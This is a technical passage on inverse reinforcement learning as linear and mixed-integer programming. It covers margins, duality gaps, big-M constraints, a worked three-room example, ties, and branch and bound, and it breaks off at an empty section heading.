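This looks like a sensible reading of the data. Room 1 is bad, rooms 2 and 3 are about equally good, and going from room 3 back to room 1 is a mistake.

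The reported margins are misleading, though, because the program computed the values as if the agent kept making its mistake in room 3. An agent that optimised this reward would go from room 3 to room 2, which makes room 3 nearly as valuable as room 2. With the correct values, the move 1→2 beats 1→3 by about 0.05 rather than the reported 1. The exact margin is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), so at γ = 0.99 it would be 0.005. The true margin in room 2 is 2.8.

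Slightly changing the required margins turns the weak margin into an error. If we require a margin of 2 in room 2 and 1 elsewhere, the LP returns the rewards (−3, 1.33, 2.22), with no reported violation in rooms 1 and 2. But room 3 now has the highest reward, and an agent in room 1 loses about 0.42 by going to room 2 instead.

One could try to fix this by letting V(s) exceed the value of the observed move. The slack is then V(s) − Q(s, observed action), and every alternative must stay at least 1 below V(s). In the three rooms, the objective value is again 6, but the reward changes to (−2, 1.22, −1.89). The true margin improves to about 1.5 in room 1 but drops to 0.1 in room 2. The required margin causes the problem because it raises V(3) a full unit above the value of either move out of room 3. It should apply only where the observed choice is correct. If we knew that the mistake was in room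 3, we could drop that choice and solve an ordinary LP. Otherwise, the program needs a way to switch the margin on or off.

### Bounding a demonstrator's loss by duality

Linear programming can exactly handle cases where the analyst needs to know only how much the demonstrator lost overall, not which choices were wrong. For a known reward, solving the MDP is itself an LP that minimises (1 − γ) Σ μ(s)V(s) subject to V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The dual of this LP has the same optimal value and maximises the reward an agent collects. Its variables d(s, a) are the discounted shares of time the agent spends taking action a in state s, and together they form the agent's occupancy measure.

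Any V that satisfies V ≥ Q gives an upper bound on what an agent can earn, and the demonstrator's occupancy measure d_E gives what the demonstrator did earn. The difference between the two is the duality gap. It is never less than the demonstrator's loss, and it equals the loss when V is optimal. Consequently, some V satisfies

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s)V(s) − Σ R(s) d_E(s, a) ≤ b, with V ≥ Q everywhere

if and only if the demonstrator earns at most b less than the best policy. Both unknowns, R and V, enter linearly. Inflating V does no good here, since it only widens the gap.

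How much the constraint restricts the reward depends on b. Suppose the three-room agent starts in room 1 and circles for ever, and consider only rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1. With b = 0, only the uniform reward satisfies the constraint. If all the reward is in room 2, the agent earns 0.332 out of a possible 0.474, a loss of 0.142. The corresponding losses are 0.157 for room 1 and 0.175 for room 3. The loss is a convex function of the reward, so no mixture of these three rewards can have a loss above 0.175. Any b of 0.175 or more therefore allows every reward, so a bound that sounds strict can rule out nothing. Even a bound that rules out some rewards limits only the total loss and doesn't identify the move that caused it.

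The alternative is to put the gap in the objective. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, work with costs instead of rewards and minimise the gap plus α times the squared distance between the costs and a prior guess. At the optimum, the gap equals the expert's excess cost over the best policy. They motivate this approach by saying that the exact conditions are infeasible for a suboptimal expert, which is true only if the allowed costs exclude trivial ones such as zero. Like the margin in the slack program, the prior guards against trivial costs, since with α = 0 a cost of zero everywhere would be optimal. A larger α gives the guess more weight relative to the demonstrations.

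### From one expert to several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, develop the duality approach for cases where only recordings are available and the expert's policy and the transition probabilities are unknown. They estimate the occupancy measure from N recordings of H steps each, loosen the constraints to allow for sampling error, and keep every reward function that has values between −1 and 1 and a duality gap of at most a chosen limit g. These reward functions form a polyhedron, so an analyst can add further linear constraints, such as human judgements that one trajectory is better than another. To avoid the zero reward, they pick the reward function under which the expert outperforms a poor policy, such as one that acts at random, by the most.

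They prove that, with high probability, the expert is nearly optimal under every reward in the set, compared with policies whose occupancy is at most B times the expert's. The shortfall is at most g, plus (1 + B)γ^H for the truncated recordings, plus terms that shrink roughly as B√(nk/N) for n states and k actions. Recordings therefore need to be long to keep the truncation term small. With three-step recordings of the circling agent, B would have to be about 3.3 to cover all policies by their criterion. The truncation term alone would then be about 3.2, but returns lie between −1 and 1, so they cannot differ by more than 2.

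Estimating everything from the data has another drawback. Their program multiplies each Bellman inequality by the observed frequency of its state and action, so the inequality for an action that never occurs reduces to 0 ≥ 0. If an expert always makes the same choice in a state, as the agent in the three rooms does, the program has no alternatives to compare with that choice. When the transitions are known, the inequalities for unseen actions can stay in the program.

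Kim and colleagues compared their LP with a maximum-likelihood method on random problems with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.95, running 200 trials per sample size. The LP generally came closer to optimal behaviour, and a tighter g worked better than a looser one. Adding human comparisons helped further. The test was simple in that the true reward was 1.0 for the first action and 0.9 for the second in every state, so always taking the first action was optimal whatever the transitions.

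Kim and colleagues (2026) replace the optimal expert with several demonstrators, each with a declared upper bound on their loss and a duality-gap constraint of the form above. The feasible reward set is the intersection of all these constraints, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The central assumption is that the declared bounds do not exclude any of the rewards the analyst is looking for.

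A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if their bound is below α/z, where z is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside those pairs. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends half the time elsewhere, a bound below 0.005 guarantees that the set shrinks. The set may still shrink with a larger bound, and the threshold is this small partly because all rewards must sum to 1.

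Two theorems limit how badly the truly optimal policy can do under any reward left in the set. In the first, the limit is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and the declared bounds on their losses are small. The second does not need a near-optimal demonstrator. For every seriously wrong reward, it needs some demonstrator whose loss nearly equals the declared bound under a correct reward and exceeds it under the wrong one. Safe but loose bounds are therefore not enough for this theorem, and the analyst has to know rather precisely how bad the demonstrators are.

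Kim and colleagues compared the method with maximum-entropy IRL on a deterministic 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that teleport the agent. Each demonstrator knew some of the portals and ignored the rest. The score is the loss of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
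| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second pair of rows is more informative because in the first pair, the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and is optimal. With 20 demonstrators who each knew a single portal, the feasible-set method combined their knowledge almost completely, while maximum entropy barely improved. However, the maximum-entropy model used the same rationality setting for every demonstrator, so the test does not show how well it would perform with settings that fit the data.

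In another experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool and made dummy calls for the others. With penalties in place of hard constraints, the feasible-set method scored a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one in 64 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent, worse than giving every answer the same score. The result is encouraging for larger problems, although the method loses the exactness of the LP there.

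In practice, the bounds may be unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring feasibility and validation performance. This is a reasonable way to tune a method, but the guarantees apply only if the resulting bounds actually hold.

### Where integer variables become necessary

Gaps in the demonstrations are one such case. If an observed action leads to an unobserved state, the program has to choose an action there to determine the state's value. It also has to choose actions in any states reached only through that one, unless the chosen actions lead back to observed states.

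Counting mistakes also requires integers, because slack variables add up the sizes of mistakes. Suppose the three-room agent had made each of its moves ten times. The slacks would still sum to at least 3, so the total penalty would be at least 30, the same as for the zero reward. The LP could then return zero as an optimal answer. A program that counts mistakes would incur a penalty of 10 for dismissing one of the three moves and could explain the other two with a non-constant reward. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts in this sense, because for deterministic policies the distance it uses between policy tables is the square root of twice the number of changed choices. Its algorithm goes through possible sets of wrong states and replacement actions and solves a smaller problem for each. On a 5 × 5 grid with up to four wrong states, it recovered an optimal policy every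 time. That search can involve about 3.2 million combinations, and the test was favourable because every planted mistake was a downward move that the optimal policy never used.

A limit on the number of rewarded states is another counting condition. The L1 penalty encourages zero rewards but cannot enforce a limit such as "at most three rewarded states". One way to enforce it is to give each state a 0/1 variable, allow a non-zero reward only where that variable is 1, and require the variables to sum to at most three.

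The environment may also have unknown discrete parts. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a grid with one blocked square in an unknown position, and an agent with one action that the observer cannot identify. It gives each candidate a 0/1 variable and requires the variables to sum to 1. Solving one LP per candidate is simpler when there are only two or three, but the number of combinations multiplies when several parts are unknown.

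The analyst may also know that the expert is imperfect. *Reward Compatibility* defines a feasible set for experts whose loss lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. The duality constraint enforces U. To enforce L, the program must find a policy that beats the expert by at least L. This constraint contains the product of two unknowns, the reward and the better policy, and selecting a deterministic policy requires 0/1 variables.

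Finally, the behaviour may serve several rewards, and the data may not record which choice served which. When this is known, LPs suffice. Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent on a 48 × 48 grid that chased 48 targets in turn, taking 2,022 actions. Given the times when the target changed, they solved one LP per stretch, in about 9 milliseconds each. The highest recovered reward was at the true target every time, and the resulting policies matched 94 per cent of the actions. Without those times, one could still solve an LP for each of the roughly two million possible stretches and combine the best ones by dynamic programming, which would take about five hours at the same speed. This method works because each target occupies one unbroken stretch of time. If episodes from agents with different aims are mixed in no particular order, each episode needs 0/1 variables that assign it to a reward.

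## Writing the mixed-integer linear program

The mixed-integer program has a 0/1 variable for each state-action pair, so it can choose actions for states with no observations and discard some of the observed actions. The analyst still has to know the transition probabilities, but the program now solves for the policy.

### The model line by line

The unknowns are the rewards R(s), the values V(s), and a variable z(s, a) for each state and action. It equals 1 if a is the optimal action in s, and 0 otherwise. The action value

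Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

is linear in the unknowns because every P(s′ | s, a) is a known number. The constraints are

V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε(1 − z(s, a)) for every s and a

V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(1 − z(s, a)) for every s and a

Σ over a of z(s, a) = 1 for every s

−Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax for every s

If z(s, a) = 1, the first two lines become V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) and V(s) ≤ Q(s, a), so V(s) = Q(s, a). If z(s, a) = 0, the first line requires the action to be worse than the best one by at least the margin ε. The second line then requires only V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M, which always holds when M is large enough. The second line is called a big-M constraint, a condition that a 0/1 variable can switch off.

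The third line makes exactly one action optimal in each state, so the z variables describe a policy. The equalities V(s) = Q(s, a) for its actions are that policy's Bellman equations, which have only one solution, so V gives the policy's true values. Since V(s) is also at least Q(s, a) for every other action, the policy is optimal. Every solution of the program therefore contains a reward, an optimal policy for it and the correct optimal values. Conversely, any reward within the bounds gives a solution if, in every state, the Q-value of the best action exceeds all others by at least ε. The slack program of the previous section did not guarantee correct optimal values, because it computed values as if the agent kept repeating its mistakes.

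If n(s, a) is the number of times the recordings show action a in state s, the objective is

minimise Σ n(s, a) (1 − z(s, a))

and its optimal value is the minimum error count. All occurrences of a choice share one variable, so they are right or wrong together. An agent that went left nine times and right once from the same state would add at least 1 to the count, since only one of the two moves can be the best.

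In a state without recordings, the z variables carry no penalty, so the solver can pick whichever action best fits the rest of the data. This choice supplies the either-or condition that the linear program lacked. In the shortened three-room data, an inflated V(3) can no longer make the reward (0, 1, −1) fit, so the move 2→3 counts as a mistake under that reward.

For n states and k actions, the program has nk binary variables, 2n continuous variables, 2nk inequalities and n equations, plus the bounds on R. It also relies on assigning rewards only to states. Zhang and Parkes (2008) observe in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* that rewards for state-action pairs can make any policy strictly optimal. With such rewards, an agent that always chose the same action in a given state could have an error count of zero, however odd its behaviour.

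### How large M has to be

M must be at least as large as the greatest possible difference between V(s) and Q(s, a), or the program will rule out legitimate rewards. Discounting provides a bound. An agent that received Rmax at every step would collect Rmax + γRmax + γ²Rmax + …, which adds up to Rmax/(1 − γ), and no value can be higher. By the same reasoning, no value or action value can be lower than −Rmax/(1 − γ). The difference is therefore at most

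M = 2Rmax / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 2, M is 40. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, derive their constant the same way, by comparing an agent that stays forever in the best state with one that stays in the worst. A similar argument in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives M = 1/(1 − γ) for a program whose variables are discounted visits instead of values.

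The bound is looser than necessary. V(s) and Q(s, a) both contain R(s), so they can differ only in the discounted value of the next state, and an M of 2γRmax/(1 − γ) is enough, which is 36 in the example. The layout of the rooms allows a much smaller M. An agent in any room i can go straight to any other room j, so V(i) ≥ R(i) + 0.9V(j). Therefore V(j) − V(i) ≤ 0.1V(j) − R(i), which is at most 2 + 2 = 4. An M of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 is therefore enough, less than a tenth of the original bound.

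An M that is too large can cause numerical errors, even though the program is still mathematically correct. Solvers work with rounded numbers and may accept z = 0.99999 as 1. With M = 100,000, that deviation lets V(s) exceed Q(s, a) by 1, which may be the whole margin. Brown, Sinha and Schaefer (2023), in *Markov Decision Process Design*, use big-M constraints of this kind to choose a system's design together with the policy for operating it. They point out that for two-level problems in general, no polynomial-time method can find a valid M unless P = NP. For discounted MDPs, the discount factor gives a simple valid M, but not necessarily a good one. With that M, their mixed-integer program ran more slowly in preliminary tests than software written for two-level problems.

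### Why the margin is necessary

If ε were 0, the zero reward would again fit everything. The solver could mark every observed action as optimal and get an error count of 0, provided the agent always chose the same action in a given state. Setting ε above zero rules out all constant rewards, because an action with z = 0 must then be strictly worse than the best one.

Only the ratio of ε to Rmax matters, because multiplying R, V, ε, Rmax and M by the same number leaves the problem unchanged. This ratio expresses how decisive the agent's preferences must be, compared with the range of rewards the analyst allows. Lowering ε never increases the error count, because every solution for a larger margin is also a solution for a smaller one. Zhang and Parkes use the same constraint in their program for a different purpose, to ensure that an agent will follow the intended policy and not another one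 that is equally good.

### The three rooms solved

The three-room program with ε = 1, Rmax = 2 and M = 40 has the objective

10(1 − z(1, 2)) + 10(1 − z(2, 3)) + 2(1 − z(3, 1))

where z(1, 2) stands for the move from room 1 to room 2, and so on. With two moves per room, there are only eight policies to check. Each move implies a comparison between two values. For example, going from room 1 to room 2 is best only if V(2) is greater than V(3).

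| Best moves from rooms 1, 2 and 3 | Order of values required | Recorded moves that become mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| to 2, 3, 1 | contradictory | none | not available |
| to 2, 3, 2 | V(2) > V(3) > V(1) | 3→1 | 2 |
| to 2, 1, 1 | V(1) > V(2) > V(3) | 2→3 | 10 |
| to 3, 3, 1 | V(3) > V(1) > V(2) | 1→2 | 10 |
| to 2, 1, 2 | V(2) > V(1) > V(3) | 2→3, 3→1 | 12 |
| to 3, 3, 2 | V(3) > V(2) > V(1) | 1→2, 3→1 | 12 |
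| to 3, 1, 1 | V(1) > V(3) > V(2) | 1→2, 2→3 | 20 |
| to 3, 1, 2 | contradictory | all three | not available |

The minimum error count is 2, and the move from room 3 to room 1 is the mistake. The circling agent enters every room, including the one with the lowest value, and entering that room can never be better than the alternative. At least one of its moves must therefore be wrong, and the program picks the one with the least evidence.

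It remains to find a reward. With the policy from the second row, the margins in rooms 1 and 2 require

0.9(V(2) − V(3)) ≥ 1 and 0.9(V(3) − V(1)) ≥ 1

Taking both at their limits and setting V(1) = 0 gives V(3) = 1.11 and V(2) = 2.22. Each reward is the value of the room minus the discounted value of the next one:

R(1) = 0 − 0.9 × 2.22 = −2

R(2) = 2.22 − 0.9 × 1.11 = 1.22

R(3) = 1.11 − 0.9 × 2.22 = −0.89

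The margin in room 3, where going to room 2 is now the best move, is 0.9 × 2.22 = 2. The true margins are therefore 1, 1 and 2, which match the program's output. The slack program's reward differed from this one only in room 3, but it gave a true margin of just 0.05 in room 1.

The mistake is unique, but the reward is not. Any reward within the bounds has a cost of 2 if

R(2) − R(3) ≥ 2.11 and R(3) − R(1) ≥ 1.11

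The objective counts only mistakes, so a solver may return any of these rewards unless the analyst adds a second criterion, such as the L1 penalty from the linear program.

Poorly chosen constants can make the program infeasible without the behaviour becoming any harder to explain. These inequalities require the highest and lowest rewards to be at least 3.22 apart, and by symmetry the same holds for the other five orders in the table. With ε = 1 and Rmax = 1.5, the rewards can be at most 3 apart, so the program has no solution. It also has no solution if M is below 2, because one of the three margins is always at least 2.

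### Genuine ties

The margin excludes constant rewards, but it also excludes every other reward under which two actions tie for best in at least one state. This is too strict, because many tasks have an absorbing state, one that the agent can never leave, such as a goal that ends the episode. All actions in that state have the same result and so the same Q. None can beat the others by ε, so the program has no solution for any data.

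Symmetry creates ties as well. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a 5 × 5 test grid in which the agent starts in the lower-left corner and the only reward is in the upper-right one. Along the diagonal between them, going up and going right are equally good. A program that requires a margin in every state would therefore reject the true reward, even if the agent behaved optimally. Zhang and Parkes give a simpler case in their paper on environment design, with two states and a choice between staying and moving. An agent that stays in both must value them equally, so no reward can make its policy strictly optimal. The program would classify staying in one of them as a mistake, although the agent may be content in either.

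One remedy is to merge any actions in a state that have identical transition probabilities before building the program. This handles absorbing states but not symmetry.

Another remedy is to allow several optimal actions in a state by replacing Σ z(s, a) = 1 with Σ z(s, a) ≥ 1. The mixed-integer program in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) contains such a condition because it is meant to offer a choice of near-optimal actions in each state. The condition also suits recordings in which an agent took two different actions in the same state about equally often. But it allows the zero reward again, with every z equal to 1. To exclude the zero reward, the objective can include a penalty δ for each additional optimal action. In the three rooms, the zero reward has three additional optimal actions and an objective value of 3δ, while the solution above still has a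 value of 2, so any δ above 2/3 excludes the zero reward. It makes sense for the penalty to increase with the number of visits, since an indifferent agent would be unlikely to choose the same action ten times out of ten.

A third possibility is to set ε = 0, keep the original sum and add one constraint over the observed states:

Σ over s and a of [ V(s) − Q(s, a) ] ≥ 1

No term in the sum is negative, and the sum is zero only if all actions tie in all these states. The constraint therefore excludes constant rewards but allows individual ties. For the three rooms, the minimum is again 2, and R(2) ≥ R(3) ≥ R(1) is now sufficient, as long as the rewards are far enough apart for the sum to reach 1. However, a single state can supply the whole sum, so a reward that makes one observed action clearly better and leaves ties everywhere else would count as a full explanation. For long recordings, the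 penalty on ties is preferable because it accounts for the amount of evidence.

### Generalised inverse reinforcement learning

Dong and Wang's *generalised* IRL, the subject of *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also looks for the optimal policy nearest to the observed one. Its policy matrix Π, with a row for each state and a column for each action, contains the same zeros and ones as the z variables. If Π₀ is the matrix of the observed policy, their program is

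minimise ‖Π − Π₀‖_F

subject to (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

where each row of P_π is the sum of the corresponding rows of the matrices P_a, weighted by the entries of Π. The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Choosing a different action in one state changes two entries, so the square of the distance is twice the number of differing states, and minimising one minimises the other.

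Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, distinguish two ways of scoring an imperfect decision. A predictability loss measures how far the decision is from an optimal one, and a suboptimality loss measures how much worse it performs. Dong and Wang's distance and the minimum error count are predictability losses, while the slacks and the duality gap in the previous section are closer to suboptimality losses.

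As printed, Dong and Wang's program is not a mixed-integer *linear* program. Ng and Russell's optimality condition is linear in R only for a known policy, and here P_π contains the unknown Π. The three rooms show what this does. Suppose the agent goes 1→2 and 2→3, and let p be the entry of Π for the move 3→1, so that p = 0 means going 3→2. Solving the Bellman equations gives

V(2) = (R(2) + 0.9 R(3) + 0.81 p R(1)) / (0.19 + 0.081 p)

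The unknown p multiplies an unknown reward in the numerator and appears again in the denominator. Dong and Wang call their program non-convex, and their search algorithm avoids the problem by fixing a policy before solving for the reward.

The second defect is that the zero reward solves the program. With R = 0, the optimality condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 for every policy, including the observed one, so Π = Π₀ attains the smallest possible distance, 0. Dong and Wang suggest adding a bound on the rewards and a penalty on their size or number, but zero satisfies any such bound and has the lowest penalty. Their experiments recovered non-zero rewards, so the implementation presumably contained a condition that the printed program omits.

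The Bellman form treats V as a set of variables, so it needs no matrix inverse. The policy then enters only through the equation V(s) = Σ z(s, a) Q(s, a). This equation still contains products of unknowns, but the two big-M inequalities replace it without approximation. The margin ε rules out the zero reward.

Weighting by counts is a further improvement. If a margin had excluded the zero reward from Dong and Wang's program, the three policies in the table with a single mistake would all have had a distance of √2, so the program would not have favoured dismissing a move seen twice over dismissing one seen ten times.

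Dong's later survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, also puts IRL in Bellman form but keeps the expert's policy fixed. It requires the expert's action to be worth at least 1 more than each alternative, allows violations with a penalty, and adds half the squared length of the vector of reward weights to the objective. This gives a convex quadratic program without integer variables. Applied to the circling agent, with one weight per room, the program cannot set the third move aside because the policy is fixed, and it returns R = 0 however large the penalty. The three gaps always sum to zero, so no reward can bring the total violation below the 3 units that the zero reward incurs, and the squared term is smallest at zero.

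### Limiting the number of rewarded states

With a 0/1 variable y(s) for each state, a cap of K rewarded states takes the form

−Rmax y(s) ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax y(s) and Σ y(s) ≤ K

Instead of capping the number of rewarded states, we can penalize it by adding λ Σ y(s) to the objective, as Dong and Wang propose.

The cap K can conflict with the margin. In the three rooms with Rmax = 2 and K = 2, the program is infeasible. One reward must be zero, and the best choice is the middle one, R(3), but R(2) must then be at least 2.11, just above the limit. Raising Rmax to 2.2 makes the program feasible, with the reward (−1.11, 2.11, 0). A cap of K = 1 is infeasible for any Rmax, because two rooms with equal rewards also have equal values, and an agent in the remaining room is then indifferent between them. A single rewarded room is therefore possible only if ties are allowed.

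For large problems, Dong and Wang write the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state, R(s) = Σ θᵢφᵢ(s). The unknowns are then the weights θᵢ instead of a separate reward for each state, so the program has fewer continuous variables but just as many binary ones. It stays linear because the reward is linear in the weights.

### Choosing between candidate environments

If the environment is one of several candidates, as with the blocked square, let T(e) be 1 for the chosen candidate and 0 for the others, and let P_e be the transition probabilities of candidate e. The expected value of the next state is then

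Σ over e and s′ of P_e(s′ | s, a) T(e) V(s′)

which contains products of two unknowns. But one factor of each product is binary, and that makes an exact linear replacement possible. Let B = Rmax/(1 − γ), the largest absolute value V can have, and put a new variable u(e, s) in place of T(e)V(s), with the constraints

−B T(e) ≤ u(e, s) ≤ B T(e)

V(s) − B(1 − T(e)) ≤ u(e, s) ≤ V(s) + B(1 − T(e))

If T(e) = 0, the first line forces u(e, s) to be 0, and the second has no effect. If T(e) = 1, the second line forces u(e, s) to equal V(s). These are McCormick inequalities. With c candidates and n states, replacing the products this way adds cn variables and 4cn inequalities. *Integer programming for weakly coupled stochastic dynamic programs with partial information* (2020) uses McCormick inequalities to turn a nonlinear planning problem with binary policy variables into an equivalent MILP. In a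 related step, *On Exact Dual and Mixed-Integer Reformulations for Finite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) introduces auxiliary variables for the products in a revenue problem and proves that the resulting MILP has the same optimal value.

However, uncertainty about the doors would not lower the circling agent's minimum error count, which is still 2. As long as the agent's own three moves lead where they did in the recordings, and the unseen moves lead to some mixture of the three rooms, every alternative is worth at least as much as the lowest-valued room, so entering that room is still a mistake.

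### Why unknown transition probabilities break linearity

Dong and Wang also allow some transition probabilities to be free, provided they are non-negative and sum to 1. The Bellman constraints then multiply two continuous unknowns, a probability and a value. Such a constraint does not describe a convex set. For example, p × v = 1 holds at p = 0.2 and v = 5 and at p = 1 and v = 1, but at their midpoint, p = 0.6 and v = 3, the product is 1.8.

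McCormick inequalities no longer give the exact product either. With B = 20, p = 0.5 and v = 0, they allow u to be anything between −10 and 10, although the true product is 0. The solver could choose values of u that make almost any move look worthwhile.

In *Bounded-Error Policy Optimization for Mixed Discrete-Continuous MDPs via Constraint Generation*, Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2025) call problems with a linear objective and constraints of this type mixed-integer bilinearly constrained programs. Solvers exist, but these programs are a harder class than MILPs. In system design, Brown and colleagues' model is likewise linear if the decisions affect only the costs, but nonlinear if they also affect the transition probabilities. Outside MDPs, Ren and colleagues find that learning a decision-maker's constraints instead of the objective leads to bilinear terms and a non-convex problem, which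 reduces to a convex program or a MILP only in special cases. If the analyst can narrow the unknown transition probabilities to a short list, the method for candidate environments makes the problem linear again.

### An early use in policy teaching

Zhang and Parkes's program for what they call policy teaching is an early example of such Bellman constraints with binary variables. An interested party wants to change an agent's behaviour but can do so only by offering rewards. In their test problem, a child walking home from school likes to stop at the park, but the parents would prefer the child to come straight home. The parents can place limited incentives on certain states, and must find the ones that lead to the behaviour they value most.

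In the basic version, the parents know the child's reward R. The unknowns are the incentives Δ(s), which cannot be negative, and the policy that the child will adopt in response. Binary variables X(s, a) represent that policy, and the constraints

V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) and V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a))

make it optimal for the combined reward R + Δ. Two further sets of values follow the same policy, one for what the parents gain and one for what the incentives cost them. The child does not maximise either of these, so the parents' value of an unchosen action may be higher or lower than that of the chosen one. Both sets therefore need big-M constraints in both directions. The program maximises the parents' gain from the starting state, subject to a budget for the expected cost.

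When the parents do not know the child's reward, R becomes a variable too, and the program contains an IRL problem. In Zhang and Parkes's method, the parents then proceed in rounds. In each round, they find a reward consistent with all behaviour so far, together with incentives that should improve the outcome if that reward is correct, and offer those incentives. If the child does not respond as predicted, its behaviour adds new constraints on R. Zhang and Parkes prove that the process ends after finitely many rounds and gives a result within a chosen tolerance of the best one that incentives can bring about by a strict margin. In simulations with up to 16 states, their best rule for choosing the next guess of the reward needed fewer than seven rounds on average. The method does more than passive IRL can, because each change to the environment tests a part of the reward that earlier behaviour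 left open. But it assumes that the child plans perfectly in every round and never misleads the parents to obtain better offers later.

With known rewards, programs with 16 states took about 20 seconds to solve on a desktop computer of the time, and those with 20 states took four to seven minutes. With five actions per state, 20 states allow about 95 trillion policies. Zhang and Parkes expected tighter bounds on the agent's reward to speed up the version with unknown rewards, because M depends on those bounds. In their experiments, they set Rmax to twice the largest reward possible in the problem.

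They also prove that policy teaching is NP-hard, even when the agent's reward is known. The proof turns the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, into a policy-teaching problem. The agent passes the items one by one and can take or leave each. Taking an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the interested party the item's value. The agent takes nothing unless the interested party offers it an extra reward equal to the item's weight, so finding the best way to spend the budget means solving the knapsack problem.

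The difficulty comes from not knowing the target policy. Zhang and Parkes's paper on environment design shows that a linear program can find the cheapest incentives for one particular policy. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) proves that a version with a finite number of steps is also NP-hard, but gives efficient approximation algorithms for problems whose states form a tree and for problems in which every action has a deterministic outcome.

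Finding the minimum error count is also NP-hard. None of these proofs covers this, but a short derivation shows it. Given any set of items and any list of comparisons between them, such as "A beats B", each item becomes an absorbing state with a single action and its own unknown reward. Each comparison becomes a state from which the agent can go to either item, and the recorded choice is the winner. That choice is correct only if the winner has the higher value. If Rmax is large enough for the margin, the items' values can be in any order, so the minimum error count is the smallest number of comparisons one must discard to remove all cycles. This is the feedback arc set problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The three rooms contain a small instance of it, since in the recorded moves room 2 beats room 3, room 3 beats room 1 and room 1 beats room 2.

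## Solving the program and what the experiments show

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many individual problems are far easier. Still, nobody can check every policy by hand for a problem much larger than the three-room example, since a grid of 25 squares with four actions has more than a quadrillion policies. Solvers for mixed-integer programs use branch and bound, a search that discards large groups of policies at once.

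### Branch and bound

The solver first lets each z take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. This turns the program into an LP, called its relaxation. Every feasible solution of the original program is also feasible for the relaxation, so the relaxation's minimum is a lower bound on the minimum error count.

If some z is fractional in the relaxed solution, the solver makes two copies of the program, one with that z fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. It solves both relaxations and keeps splitting. It abandons any copy that has no solution, or whose lower bound is no better than the cost of the best whole-number solution so far, called the incumbent. The incumbent's cost is an upper bound on the minimum. Gimelfarb and colleagues call the difference between the upper and lower bounds the optimality gap, and a gap of zero proves that the incumbent is optimal.

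The three-room program, with ε = 1, Rmax = 2 and M = 40, is small enough to follow this by hand. Let x be 1 − z for the recorded move in a room, so that x is the fraction of the move that the relaxed program counts as a mistake. The constraints for that room then include

V ≤ Q(recorded) + 40x and V ≥ Q(alternative) + 1 − x

which together give

Q(recorded) − Q(alternative) ≥ 1 − 41x

The left-hand sides for the three rooms add up to zero for any reward, so the three fractions must add up to at least 3/41. A full mistake adds 2 to the objective in room 3 and 10 in the other rooms, so the objective is smallest when the whole 3/41 is in room 3. The relaxed minimum is therefore 6/41, or about 0.15, while the true minimum is 2. The reward (−2, 1.22, −1.82) attains this relaxed minimum. Even the zero reward, which the margin was supposed to exclude, gives an objective of only 22/41, or about 0.54,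 in the relaxed program. It needs a fraction of 1/41 in each room and an inflated value of 9.76 everywhere.

Rounding does not rescue the relaxed solution. The fraction in room 3 is 0.07, and rounding it to zero would make all three recorded moves correct, which is impossible. The solver has to branch:

| Decisions fixed so far | Bound with M = 40 | Bound with M = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 1.30 |
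| 3→1 is a mistake | 2 | 2 |
| 3→1 is correct | 0.73 | 6.52 |
| 3→1 is correct, 1→2 is a mistake | 10 | not needed |
| 3→1 and 1→2 are correct | 0.73 | not needed |
| 3→1 and 1→2 are correct, 2→3 is a mistake | 10 | not needed |
| All three are correct | no solution | not needed |

The second LP gives a whole-number solution with an objective value of 2. This solution is optimal, but with M = 40 the third LP gives a lower bound of only 0.73, so the solver cannot yet rule out a lower value. The gap is 63 per cent, and closing it takes four more LPs, making seven in all for a problem with eight policies. With M = 3.6, the value that the layout of the rooms allows, the third LP closes the gap.

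A solver could also use the fact that every possible objective value is even, so any lower bound above zero can be rounded up to 2. This works here because the minimum is so small. If the minimum were 40 mistakes, rounding a bound of 0.15 up to 2 would help very little.

If the solver reaches its time limit, the incumbent solution and the lower bound are still useful. The incumbent gives a reward with a correct optimal policy and a complete list of the agent's mistakes, though perhaps not the shortest list. The lower bound means that the agent made at least that many mistakes under every allowed reward.

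### What a large M costs

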